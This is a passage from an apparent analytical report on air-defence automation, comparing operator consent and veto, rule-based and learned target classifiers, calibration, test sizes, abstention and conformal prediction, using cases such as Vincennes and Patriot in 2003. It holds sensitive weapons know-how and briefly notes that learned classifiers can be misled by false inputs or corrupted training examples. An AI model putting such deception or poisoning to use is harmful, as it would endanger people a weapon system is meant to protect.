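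Even without such distrust, two batteries with overlapping coverage should not choose their settings separately. Under veto, if both flag the same friend and each operator independently stops 40% of shots at friends, both stop only 16% of the time. Under consent, both withhold approval from a friend 25% of the time, and both fail to approve an attacker only 1% of the time. At p = 0.82, the expected loss is then 14.3 with consent at both batteries and 15.3 with veto at both, so consent is better, whereas veto is better for a single battery. The operators' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real difference would be smaller.

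### Who notices when to change back

An incoming missile gives a crew an obvious reason to switch to a more permissive setting. They have no comparable cue to switch back, because the end of an attack is only a period in which no missile arrives. By then the crew may be tired, or the officer who ordered the change may have gone off watch.

Forgetting to revisit the setting when attacks decline can lead to large losses. In the Emirates in March 2026, the number of incoming weapons fell about fivefold in three weeks. If the odds that a flagged target is hostile fall by the same factor from p = 0.82, p becomes about 0.48, and the chance that the target is friendly rises from 0.18 to about 0.52. With the first operator and equal losses, automatic fire then has an expected loss of 52 per flagged target, compared with 31 for consent.

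One remedy is to make a permissive setting expire. A commander might authorise automatic fire for 30 minutes, after which the weapon would revert to consent unless someone renewed the order. Expiry during an attack would be dangerous, so the crew would need a warning beforehand, and on a ship expecting sea-skimming missiles the weapon might revert to veto instead. Naming one person on each watch who has to justify keeping the setting also helps, since a shared duty is easy to neglect.

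The 2003 F/A-18 case shows why a change back must cover the whole combination of settings. If the order to ready the launchers had also put the battery into semi-automatic mode, someone would have had to approve the shot. Against a real missile, that approval would have delayed the shot by a few seconds. A measure that adds less delay is for the battery to read back what the order will do, including whether any track already meets the firing criteria.

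### A veto of a few seconds

Critics of automatic weapons often object that a veto means little if the operator has only a few seconds to use it, and the calculation supports them. If the first operator answers in time for only 40% of flagged targets, and judges those as well as before, the expected loss under veto at p = 0.82 rises from 14.9 to 16.5, close to the 18 of fully automatic fire. Under consent it rises from 17.2 to 54.9, because the weapon now does not fire at most attackers. Requiring consent from such a hurried operator would therefore be worse than allowing a veto against fast missiles, although at p = 0.10 consent would still be much safer.

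The operator's attention matters as well as the time available. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process while leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions can make the operator's job harder. Hawley describes the same effect in air defence, where operators with little to do from moment to moment are slow to notice that something is wrong and to take back control. American rules required "positive human control" of such systems, but he writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Such an operator might fail to use even the 44 seconds available against the slow missile in the first section.

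A short veto period can still be useful if the operator has decided beforehand what to veto. An operator who knows that a damaged friendly jet will return within ten minutes can plan to stop any shot in the direction it will come from, and then needs only to recognise that direction. Being able to abort the missile in flight also gives the operator more time. In the earlier example, the interceptor flew for ten seconds, so an operator with six seconds before launch would have up to 16 seconds in all.

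If operators in realistic exercises stop only a few of the shots at friendly targets, the veto provides little protection, and the commander should choose the weapon's firing criteria, sectors and hours of use as if no operator could stop it.

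## How do learned targeting systems differ from rule-based ones?

When no operator can stop a shot in time, whether the weapon fires depends on how its computer classifies the track. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, as public sources describe them, are rule-based systems, in which the computer applies criteria that people wrote down, such as limits on speed and height. To build a learned system, engineers collect examples with known answers. A program then adjusts thousands of internal numbers until the system's outputs closely match those answers, so nobody has to write down how an airliner differs from a missile.

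### One airliner in two systems

The track that USS Vincennes recorded in 1988 is useful for comparing learned and rule-based systems because investigators identified the aircraft and published its measurements. Just before the launch, Iran Air flight 655 was climbing through about 13,000 feet (4 km) on a civil airway at 385 knots (198 m/s) and answering IFF only in Mode 3.

Navies keep their weapons' exact firing criteria secret, but in 2002 Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, described a rule set for rating how threatening an aircraft is. It grew out of a U.S. Navy research programme that followed the Stark and Vincennes disasters. The rules give each track a rating from 1 to 7, but they don't establish whose aircraft it is or fire a weapon. They imitate sailors with air-defence experience on Aegis ships:

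1. The program starts from a template for one type of aircraft, such as an airliner, with a starting threat rating and an expected range for each cue.
2. It checks six cues: where the aircraft came from, its IFF replies, intelligence reports, its height, its distance from known air routes and its radar emissions.
3. Each cue can move the threat rating up or down. A value outside the expected range also lowers the track's fit with the template.
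4. If all six values are in range, the program stops. Otherwise it goes on to further cues, such as speed and course, until the fit recovers or the cues run out.

With an airliner template, flight 655's civil code, its airway and the lack of radar emissions would all have fitted. The intelligence warnings, and its takeoff from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, would probably have raised the rating. If these had sent the program on to speed, one of the published examples shows how much that would have mattered. Near a coast, 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. If the addition grows evenly between those speeds, 385 knots adds

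0.2 + (385 − 250) ÷ (500 − 250) × (1.8 − 0.2) ≈ 1.1

An officer who thinks 1.1 points is too much for an aircraft with a civil code can find that rule and argue about it.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a learned classifier built to help fighter pilots. It works on one second of data at a time, with 50 readings of each of nine measurements: velocity and acceleration in three directions each, height, turn rate and radar cross-section, which is how strongly the target reflects radar. The paper's best single network uses 99 inputs, made by reducing each measurement to 11 statistics, such as its mean and maximum.

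Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by fitted weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a curve. Two layers of 99 units lead to eight outputs, one for each type of target: air-to-air missile, bomber, airliner, civilian helicopter, military helicopter, fighter, small civilian aircraft and small drone. If every unit connects to all those in the next layer, as is usual, the network contains

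(100 × 99) + (100 × 99) + (100 × 8) = 20,600

fitted numbers. A standard formula then turns the eight outputs, z₁ to z₈, into scores that add up to 1:

score for type i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z₈))

This network receives only an aircraft's motion and radar reflection. It gets no IFF replies or information about airports or air routes, which were the best evidence that flight 655 was an airliner. Bhutia and colleagues trained it on simulated flights, in which airliners fly at 75 to 105 m/s and fighters at 50 to 390 m/s. At 198 m/s, flight 655 was almost twice as fast as any airliner in the training data, but well within the range for fighters and helicopters. The network would probably have given "airliner" a low score, though nobody has run the track through it.

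A written rule that airliners never exceed 105 m/s would have caused the same mistake, but an air-defence officer who read it would have objected at once because airliners cruise at more than twice that speed. The learned system encodes the limit in 20,600 numbers, so people can find it only by checking the training examples or testing the system on a fast airliner.

### What an operator can inspect, change and predict

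| | Rule-based system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The limits, and which of them a track met | The inputs and scores; engineers can also examine the training examples |
| Change | A single limit or weight | The score required before the weapon may fire; engineers can change the examples and retrain |
| Predict | Whether a given track will match, if the rules are few | Only roughly, from how the system handled similar tracks |

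The rule set in the middle column is small and tidy, but real ones can be much messier. Das (2019) simulated an air defence in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* that rates threats by range, speed, height, angle of approach, type of target and likely intent. The first five factors have three levels each and intent has five groups, which gives 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 possible combinations. Das wrote rules for only some of them and let the computer interpolate the rest. An operator who had read every written rule could therefore still be surprised by the rating of a track that fell between two of them.

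Das's system gives users one simple control, a "conflict level" that runs from 0 in peacetime to 1 in full-scale war. It changes how the rules treat a target's likely intent. Designers can add a similar control to a learned system, but it has to act on the scores or on a separate input.

Readable rules can also contain people's bad habits. Liebhaber and Feher found that experienced sailors did not switch to another template when the evidence conflicted with the one they had in mind. The sailors explained away about 36% of the unexpected values, and the rule set allows for such explanations too. The rule set's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced sailors, so they accounted for about half the variation. The reported significance level implies that the comparison covered only about ten tracks. It also measured agreement with sailors, who can be wrong about an aircraft.

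The proposed display seems more useful than the ratings. A bar beside each cue shows how much that cue raised or lowered the threat rating, so an officer can quickly see when, for example, a high rating comes mostly from the aircraft's origin. Engineers can approximate this display for a learned system by changing one input at a time and recording how the score changes. But the effect of speed may depend on height and turn rate, so the separate effects may not add up to the score.

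### Criteria that are too broad, and inputs that are new

Patriot's written rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado jet. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers kept looking for technical fixes for misclassification, including greater use of artificial intelligence.

Systems that learn from examples still rely on broad criteria. Bhutia and colleagues had no real combat tracks to train their network on, so they simulated tracks within limits taken from experts or historical data. These limits are also written rules, and those for fighters are very wide, covering heights up to 50,000 feet and a large range of speeds. The network can learn finer distinctions within the limits, but only if the simulated aircraft fly like real ones.

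Written rules can also become outdated. In 1959 NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, stopped requiring aircraft in its domestic zones to be identified if they flew no faster than 150 knots and no higher than 3,000 feet (4,000 feet in Alaska). That was reasonable when slow, low aircraft were mostly light planes, but many small attack drones would now qualify for the same exemption.

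Learned systems, like rule-based ones, can fail when people use them in conditions that differ from those in which engineers trained or tested them. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 Defense One report, describes an experimental U.S. Air Force program that had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. When the program had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time.

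The figure comes from a general's remarks rather than a published test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change reduced accuracy. The figure is also a poor guide to how accurate recognition programs are five years later. But the difficulty he described remains. Armed forces have plenty of pictures from some angles and very few from others, and they can't photograph an enemy's missiles whenever they like.

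Bhutia and colleagues trained their system on 70% of the simulated flights and tested it on 20%, all from the same generator, so they did not test it on unfamiliar conditions. The best single network classified 81% of the one-second samples correctly. A test with a different simulator, or a few real flights, would have been harder and more informative.

A rule-based system can respond to something new by reporting that no rule matches. A simple learned classifier can't do this, because it always divides a total score of 1 among the types it knows. Bhutia and colleagues' eight types do not include birds or balloons, so a classifier limited to those types would have to label a goose as some kind of aircraft or missile. Engineers can add an "other" type, but its training examples will never include everything that may turn up.

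### Where learned classifiers may do better

Learned systems are promising for small drones, which are hard to identify using limits on speed and height. A drone and a large bird can fly at the same speed and height and reflect about the same amount of radar energy. But a drone's spinning propellers and a bird's beating wings add different small frequency changes, known as micro-Doppler, to the echo.

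The change in frequency is 2v ÷ λ, the formula given earlier for Phalanx. At a wavelength of 2 cm, a propeller tip moving at 100 m/s can shift the frequency by up to 10,000 Hz, and a wing moving at 3 m/s by about 300 Hz. A programmer could in principle set a limit between the two, but the blades are small, their echoes are weak, and the pattern changes with the angle and the model of drone. A program trained on thousands of echoes can combine many faint differences that nobody would think to write into a rule.

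*Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026), a survey of how to monitor crowded low airspace, describes radar signatures of this kind as especially attractive for targets that do not cooperate, because the target doesn't have to transmit anything and the method works in poor light. The survey also notes that every type of sensor has limits, which is why researchers increasingly combine several. These are good reasons to expect fewer balloons and birds among the targets, although field results from an actual weapon would be stronger evidence.

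Even a perfect classifier of this kind cannot recognise a friendly target, such as the government drone that a laser crew shot down at Fort Hancock. A learned classifier can use IFF replies and flight plans if its designers include them as inputs, but it then depends on them as much as a rule-based system does.

### Confidence scores

A learned system's scores look like the probability p that the engagement threshold requires, but they can be used as p only if the system is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, nine in ten of the tracks scored at 90% are identified correctly.

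The Air Force program was badly calibrated. It was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Suppose an air-defence classifier had the same fault and labelled a track "hostile" when the only innocent explanation was an airliner with 200 people aboard. If missing an attacker would lead to 40 deaths, the crew should fire only when the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 83%, so a crew that trusted the score would fire. At a true probability of 25%, firing leads to 0.75 × 200 = 150 expected deaths, and holding fire leads to 0.25 × 40 = 10. If the innocent explanation were a two-person fighter, the threshold would be 5%, and the crew should fire whether the true probability was 25% or 90%. Poor calibration does harm when the threshold lies between the stated and the true probability.

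Scores can also mislead because of the mix of targets in the training examples. Bhutia and colleagues used 500 simulated flights of each type, so one flight in eight was a missile. Over Iraq in 2003, there were nine threatening missiles among about 41,000 friendly flights. If a classifier was well calibrated on its training mix, and missiles and aircraft look the same in use as they did in training, then

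true odds of a missile = stated odds × (ratio of missiles to aircraft in use ÷ ratio in training)

Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft and gives a track a score of 99% for "missile", which is odds of 99 to 1:

| Missiles per friendly aircraft in use | True probability when the score is 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 to 10 | 91% |
| 1 to 100 | 50% |
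| 9 to 41,000 | 2% |

When missiles become rarer than they were in the training examples, a learned classifier can still tell them from aircraft as well as before. But its score includes the base rate from those examples, and someone has to replace it with the real one. Written limits need the same adjustment, but they usually come without a percentage, so they are less likely to give an operator false precision. The officers Liebhaber and Feher consulted wanted ratings of high, medium and low to avoid that false precision.

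Bhutia and colleagues tried to make their scores more cautious. They first move part of each score to "could be anything", in proportion to the network's measured error rate. Then, if two similar types have nearly equal scores, they move most of what is left to an answer that covers both. Suppose the best network gives 50% to bomber, 40% to airliner and 10% to everything else. Its error rate was 19%, so the first two scores shrink to 40.5% and 32.4%. The joint answer "bomber or airliner" receives their sum minus their difference:

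(40.5 + 32.4) − (40.5 − 32.4) = 64.8%

This is much more useful than "bomber". A ship with a threshold of 83% would hold fire on such a track even if every bomber in the area were hostile, whereas the label "bomber" might have led it to fire.

The method reached 88% accuracy by combining three classifiers and carrying their results forward from one second to the next. That figure is not fully comparable with the single network's 81%, because "bomber or airliner" counted as correct when the target was either one. The allowance for error comes from tests on familiar data, so if a new radar raised the real error rate to 75%, the system would still allow for only 19%.

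Their system also predicts whether a target is hostile, with 93% accuracy, using written rules alongside the learned classification. A simulated target counts as attacking when it is pointing at the pilot's own aircraft and getting closer. That definition may be sensible in a dogfight between two aircraft, but flight 655 was also closing on Vincennes. A high score shows that the program can recover the researchers' definition, not that it can identify what a pilot intends.

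### Misleading inputs

An enemy can try to mislead either kind of system. If they learn a rule-based system's written limits, they can try to stay on the harmless side of them, so armed forces keep the limits secret. A learned system has no short list of limits to leak, but it may depend on some accidental feature of its training data that its engineers have not noticed. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the Air Force test to Defense One, took it as a reminder that false data could deceive such programs. In that test, though, an ordinary change of sensor and angle caused the errors, without any deception.

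Learned systems can also be trained on corrupted examples, a risk that written rules do not have, since a person can at least read a rule before approving it. A second sensor that works on a different principle is good protection for both kinds of system, because an input that misleads one sensor may not mislead the other.

### After an update, and after an accident

If someone tightens a written limit, an engineer can say beforehand which tracks will stop matching. The effects of retraining a network are harder to predict because all of its weights can change at once. If a new version raises accuracy from 81% to 88% on the same tracks, it still gets 12% wrong, and the old version may have got all of those right. A battery might then misclassify aircraft that its crew had come to trust it to identify.

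Engineers can catch many such changes by running both versions on stored tracks and listing every difference. Rule-based systems sometimes need the same check, because changing one setting can have unexpected effects through another, as happened with the Patriot launchers in 2003.

A learned system can also become out of date when enemies introduce new drones or allies introduce new aircraft. *The Battle with Data*, an article on machine learning for military planners from Marine Corps University, recommends tracking how current a system's training is. An operator coming on watch could then see that the classifier had not been trained on a type of aircraft that arrived last month. Written criteria should be dated for the same reason.

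After an accident, investigators can check which of a rule-based system's criteria the track met. The British inquiry into the Tornado did this and could identify which criteria should have been narrower. With a learned system, investigators can run the recorded data through the same network and vary the speed or height to see when the answer changes. They can learn which inputs mattered this way, but they may still not know why training made them matter. Simpson could say that the Air Force had used the wrong training data, but that explanation fits almost any failure of this sort.

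Either kind of investigation depends on a recording, and the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 reportedly had no working recorder.

### What armed forces are using and testing

Much of the new equipment sold as AI is for shooting down small drones. "AI" can refer to several jobs: detecting an object, classifying it, identifying whose it is, aiming at it or deciding to fire. Public accounts often fail to distinguish these.

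The U.S. Army tested a counter-drone gun at Aberdeen Proving Ground in April 2026. The Army's own account, *Armaments Center’s new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones* (Barth, 2026), describes software that aims a remotely operated weapon at small drones while the vehicle carrying it is moving. Engineers adapted the software from a reconnaissance aircraft project to shoot upwards from the ground. The system destroyed drones in the tests, but Barth gives no hit rate. Barth mentions neither machine learning nor identification, so the system is best understood as automatic aiming. Better aim makes a shot more likely to hit, whether the drone is hostile or friendly.

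The Marine Corps has gone further towards automatic recognition by choosing Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount from Allen Control Systems, for its light air-defence system, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (July 2026). The maker says that Bullfrog's software detects, identifies and tracks targets, and that an operator approves fire, which is the consent setting. "Identifies" here probably means recognising that something is a drone, since a gun's own sensors are poorly suited to finding out who owns the drone. According to the headline, the gun can also track people, so the list of things it is allowed to aim at is an important setting.

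Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* covers Edda, a competing turret for use against groups of small drones. The maker claims that Edda has been through many tests but has disclosed no details, so it is impossible to tell which tasks the software has learned or how well it does them.

Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones by ramming them, need to recognise a target during the final approach. On 8 July 2026, American soldiers tested one called Bumblebee at Fort Benning in Georgia. New software is supposed to let it detect, intercept and hit small drones autonomously. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reports that operators and Army officials saw progress but did not think the technology was ready for production. Their judgement deserves more weight than a maker's claim because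 they have to use the drone. When an interceptor finds its own target, it matters a great deal where the crew sends it, because it may find a friendly drone there.

Ukrainian companies have a lot of recent experience with drones that recognise targets. All those that spoke to Military Times said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one said this was to keep civilians from being hit. The companies were describing their own products, and were discussing strikes rather than air defence.

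The clearest official description of learned classification comes from another U.S. Army project, aided target recognition. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* (October 2026) reports that the Army trains its models on images of targets from a range of environments so that the models can find hidden or camouflaged objects. The Army has tried the software with an operational unit, improved it using the soldiers' comments, and plans a live flight test in Arizona. The software helps drone crews find targets and does not defend against aircraft, and the Army has released no accuracy figures. Training on varied environments is a sensible response to the 2021 failure, but only a test in an environment missing from the training images would show whether it works.

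Public reports contain much less about learned decision aids for ships and missile batteries. The closest examples are Air Force trials of AI tools that help staff plan attacks on targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports useful results and also "hallucinations", which are plausible but false outputs. It also describes older trials of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. An air-defence crew would have much less time than a planning staff to notice a false output.

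In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey suggests keeping such tools to narrow tasks, so that operators can still judge what a result ought to look like and question one that seems wrong. Telling birds from drones near a base is a good example, because an operator with a good camera can check the answer. A crew classifying a fast track 40 km from their ship at night could not make such a check, and would have to rely on tests done beforehand by someone else.

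## How can a learned system's errors be measured and limited before it is enabled?

Mistaken engagements are rare, so a test of a learned classifier has to be very large before a clean result means much.

### How many trials without an error?

Let x be the chance that the system labels a friendly track hostile. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without an error is (1 − x)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of x at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

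(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − x) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small x, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, so

x ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 333. It takes 61,500 error-free trials to show that the rate is below one in 20,500, the Patriot rate per friendly flight in 2003. A single error raises the requirement to about 97,000 trials, and two errors to about 129,000. Few pilots would be content with the 2003 rate, and a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials.

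The same arithmetic applies to missed attackers, which are much harder to collect. Even if Patriot stopped all nine missiles it engaged in 2003, the upper bound on its failure rate is 28%. (With so few trials, 3 ÷ n is too rough, and this figure comes from the exact equation.)

### Tracks that count for less

The calculation only works if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that repeating identical conditions provides some data on a system's variability but does not characterise it across the conditions it could meet. Suppose 600 aircraft each fly past a battery 100 times. If the system misclassifies one of them, it will probably do so on several passes. With m passes per aircraft and a correlation ρ between errors on the same aircraft, the test is worth roughly

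n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. With ρ at only 0.1, the 60,000 tracks are worth about 5,500, and the upper bound rises from one in 20,000 to about one in 1,800.

Simulated tracks are easy to produce, but handling a million of them without an error only limits the error rate inside the simulator. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", so testers need simulation. It also says they should keep comparing the simulator's predictions with physical tests.

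Peacetime tracks are real, but most are too easy to test a system well. Suppose a system never errs on routine flights but misclassifies one in 500 difficult ones, such as damaged jets with silent transponders. If 1% of peacetime flights are difficult, the overall error rate is one in 50,000, and the system has a 29% chance of passing 61,500 trials without an error. If 10% of wartime flights are difficult, the error rate rises to one in 5,000, about four times the 2003 rate.

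Testers need far fewer trials if they deliberately fly difficult tracks. In this example, a wartime error rate below one in 20,500 requires an error rate below one in 2,050 on difficult tracks, which takes 6,150 error-free trials instead of 61,500. But testers have to know which tracks are difficult and how common those will be. A learned system may fail on tracks that people find easy, and the Department of Defense guidebook puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and other conditions in the "billions to trillions".

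A system's errors need to be measured again after an update, because retraining can change its output for any track. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in the guidebook, requires further testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Running the new version on stored tracks is quick, but developers who have seen the old errors may have fitted the system to them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires testers to keep a separate set of test data that developers never see. The set has to include examples unlike the training data, and testers should enlarge it over time.

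Repeated attempts also weaken a test. A version whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit 20 such versions, each tested in fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Readers of a test report therefore need to know how many versions failed before this one passed.

### Recalibrating confidence scores

A network's raw scores are often too confident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a number T before converting them into scores. Engineers choose the T that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled tracks that the network has not trained on.

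With two types, dividing by T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, which become about 10 to 1, or 91%. The type with the highest score stays the same, so this changes the system's confidence but not its accuracy. The scores still need the base-rate correction described in the previous section.

Very high scores are the hardest to check. To show that a score of 99.99% means fewer than one error in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tracks with that score and no errors among them.

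How well recalibration works also depends on the conditions in which engineers did it. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-recognition networks on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and degraded with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On clean pictures the gap was about 4 percentage points. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the gap for networks trained on satellite or aerial pictures was 40.0 points before recalibration by temperature scaling and 40.3 after it.

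That result makes sense because the engineers chose T using clean pictures, on which the networks' confidence was mostly justified. Averaging several networks helped somewhat. A different kind of final layer roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. The faults were simulated in photographs, so the figures do not apply to radar tracks, but a T chosen in peacetime would have the same weakness.

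### Letting the system abstain

A system can also decline to decide. It then passes the track to a person or, if there is no time, holds fire. Chow's rule, named after an early researcher on machines that read printed characters, says when this is worthwhile. Let c be the expected loss from referring a track to a person, including the delay and the person's own mistakes. The three expected losses, if every shot hits, are:

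Fire: (1 − p) × F

Hold fire: p × L

Refer: c

The system can fire on a track, hold fire or refer the track to an operator, and it should choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile. Firing then has (1 − p) × F expected deaths, where F is the number of people killed if the track is friendly. Holding fire has p × L, where L is the number killed if a hostile track is left alone, and referring has c. The system therefore refers a track when p is between c ÷ L and 1 − c ÷ F. If L is 40, c is 4 and F is 200, as for an airliner, it refers any track with p between 10% and 98%. If the friendly aircraft would be a two-person fighter, no value of p makes referral worthwhile unless c is below about 1.9.

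Researchers call the share of cases that a system decides itself its coverage. Widening the range of referred cases usually reduces errors among the rest, at the price of lower coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores 100 attackers and 10,000 friends:

| Score for "hostile" | Attackers | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 78 | 2 |
| 50–95% | 17 | 8 |
| Below 50% | 5 | 9,990 |

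The system fires at every track above 95% and none below 50%, which leaves 25 doubtful tracks in between. If a person decides on these, we assume it is the first operator from the section on consent and veto, who approves 90% of shots at attackers in time but also 50% of shots at friends. Each missed attacker kills 40 people.

| Doubtful tracks | Friends hit | Attackers missed | Deaths if friends are fighters (crew of two) | Deaths if they are transports (40 aboard) | Deaths if they are airliners (200 aboard) |
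|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System fires | 10 | 5 | 220 | 600 | 2,200 |
| System holds fire | 2 | 22 | 884 | 960 | 1,280 |
| Operator decides | 6 | 6.7 | 280 | 508 | 1,468 |

Holding fire on doubtful tracks cuts mistaken engagements from 10 to 2 but raises missed attackers from 5 to 22. It saves lives only in the airliner column. Coverage, the share of tracks the system decides itself, is misleading here because it is still 99.75% even though the system abstains on 17% of the attackers.

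Abstaining on low-confidence cases helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and distribution shift can remove that difference. On clean pictures, Lehmann and colleagues' networks were more accurate when they skipped the 10% of cases in which they were least confident. As the pictures became more degraded, this gain fell to zero, and skipping cases made the most overconfident networks slightly less accurate.

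*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports the same trend on artificial data and on a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital system. In that work, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the choice of cases to skip, because it mostly preserves the order of the scores. A system that skips its least confident tenth will therefore skip nearly the same cases as before.

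A system may also fail to become less confident when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it received a third as many video frames. An air defence system that has to fire early also has less evidence, because it has received fewer radar echoes from the target. Designers could require a minimum number of echoes, or make the system abstain on any track that is far from all its training examples. Lehmann and colleagues consider signals other than confidence more promising, but they did not show that these signals restore calibration.

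### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. For a list that should be right 90% of the time:

1. Engineers set aside labelled tracks, say 99, that the network has not trained on.
2. For each one, they calculate a misfit value, which is 1 minus the score the network gave to the correct type.
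3. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new track, the system lists every type with a misfit value of 0.85 or less, meaning a score of at least 15%.

If the new track scores 60% for missile, 25% for fighter and 10% for airliner, the list is "missile or fighter". A weapon with cautious settings would fire only if every type on the list was hostile.

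The guarantee does not depend on how the network works. If the new track comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration tracks, its misfit value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 tracks would not change the probabilities.

Engineers need to calibrate the system separately for friends and attackers, because with nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, a system could leave "missile" off the list every time a missile appeared and still be right more than 99.9% of the time. To guarantee that "friend" is missing for no more than one friend in 20,500, they need at least 20,499 friendly calibration tracks. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if "friend" is on every list, so the weapon never fires.

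That number is about a third of 61,500 because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. The set they did draw could produce a limit that is too loose. To be 95% sure that this particular limit is strict enough, they again need 61,500 tracks.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means how often the list contains the right answer. The coverage guarantee weakens when conditions in use differ from those in calibration. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies the method to language models, shows that the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. In its experiments, coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum, even on much harder questions than those used for calibration.

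The theoretical minimum gives air defenders little assurance because they can accept only tiny error rates. Nobody can measure before a war how far its conditions will differ from those used for calibration, and a distance of just 0.01 could raise a guaranteed error rate of one in 20,500 to about one in 100, roughly 200 times higher.

The damage from changed conditions varies. In a numerical example in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a 90% guarantee gave 94.6% coverage after conditions changed, because the new cases happened to be easier. On a weapon, such extra caution means longer lists and more missed attackers. At the other extreme, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. On the tasks where the method failed worst, the misfit values had moved by 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the old and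 new values no longer overlap.

Engineers can adapt conformal prediction to some changes in the data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested new mixtures of 26 known groups of data. The standard method missed its coverage target on some of them, while three adaptive versions met it. A version built for the worst case also met the target but was far more conservative than necessary. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also recovered some of the lost coverage on standard image collections, but with longer lists of possible labels. The adaptive versions are better suited to a change in the mix of familiar aircraft than to the arrival of a new type.

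### Limits outside the classifier

The expected number of mistaken engagements is the error rate multiplied by the number of friendly tracks at which the weapon is free to fire. With one error per 20,500 friendly flights, the expected number over 41,000 flights is two. If blocked sectors and restricted hours prevent the weapon from firing at 90% of those flights, the expected number falls to 0.2, provided the remaining flights are no harder to classify. The commander can make this reduction without knowing the error rate, but attackers can use the blocked sectors too. Limiting the system to one class of target, such as small drones, helps less because it relies on the classifier to identify that class. A fixed limit on measured speed or size is safer.

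Such limits should run in separate, simpler software. The guidebook calls this arrangement runtime assurance, in which a predictable "wrapper" monitors the autonomous system and can force it into a fail-safe condition. It also warns that the safety boundary is hard to define. For a weapon, even the fail-safe condition is debatable, because holding fire to protect an airliner could leave the ship undefended against a real attack.

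An independent IFF check can block any shot at a track that has given a valid friendly reply. Suppose the classifier mistakes one friend in 2,000 for an attacker and 5% of friends fail to reply. If the two failures are unrelated, only one friend in 40,000 is in danger. But a damaged jet may both fly strangely and have a dead transponder. If half of the misclassified friends fail to reply, one friend in 4,000 is in danger. The check is also less independent if the classifier already uses IFF as an input, because a missing reply then makes the classifier more likely to label a friend as an attacker and also prevents the check from blocking the shot.

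Before giving the system authority to fire, an armed force can run it on live radar with the launchers disconnected. The system records each track it would have fired at, and people later establish what the track was. A site that observes 500 different friendly flights a day would collect 61,500 in 123 days without endangering any of them. The trial should include neighbouring batteries because, according to Hawley, interference between radars created the false missile in the 2003 F/A-18 case. The trial will reveal little about how often the system misses attackers, since hardly any will appear.

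The force should also write down beforehand what would make it switch the system off. Suppose a unit observes 7,000 friendly flights a week and will withdraw the system's authority to fire after two wrong "hostile" labels in one week. If the true error rate is one in 20,500 flights, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one week in 21. If the rate is ten times higher, the first week has an 85% chance of triggering it. Without a written rule, a crew can explain away each wrong label separately, and it has a motive to do so after a few quiet weeks.

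### What official testers require

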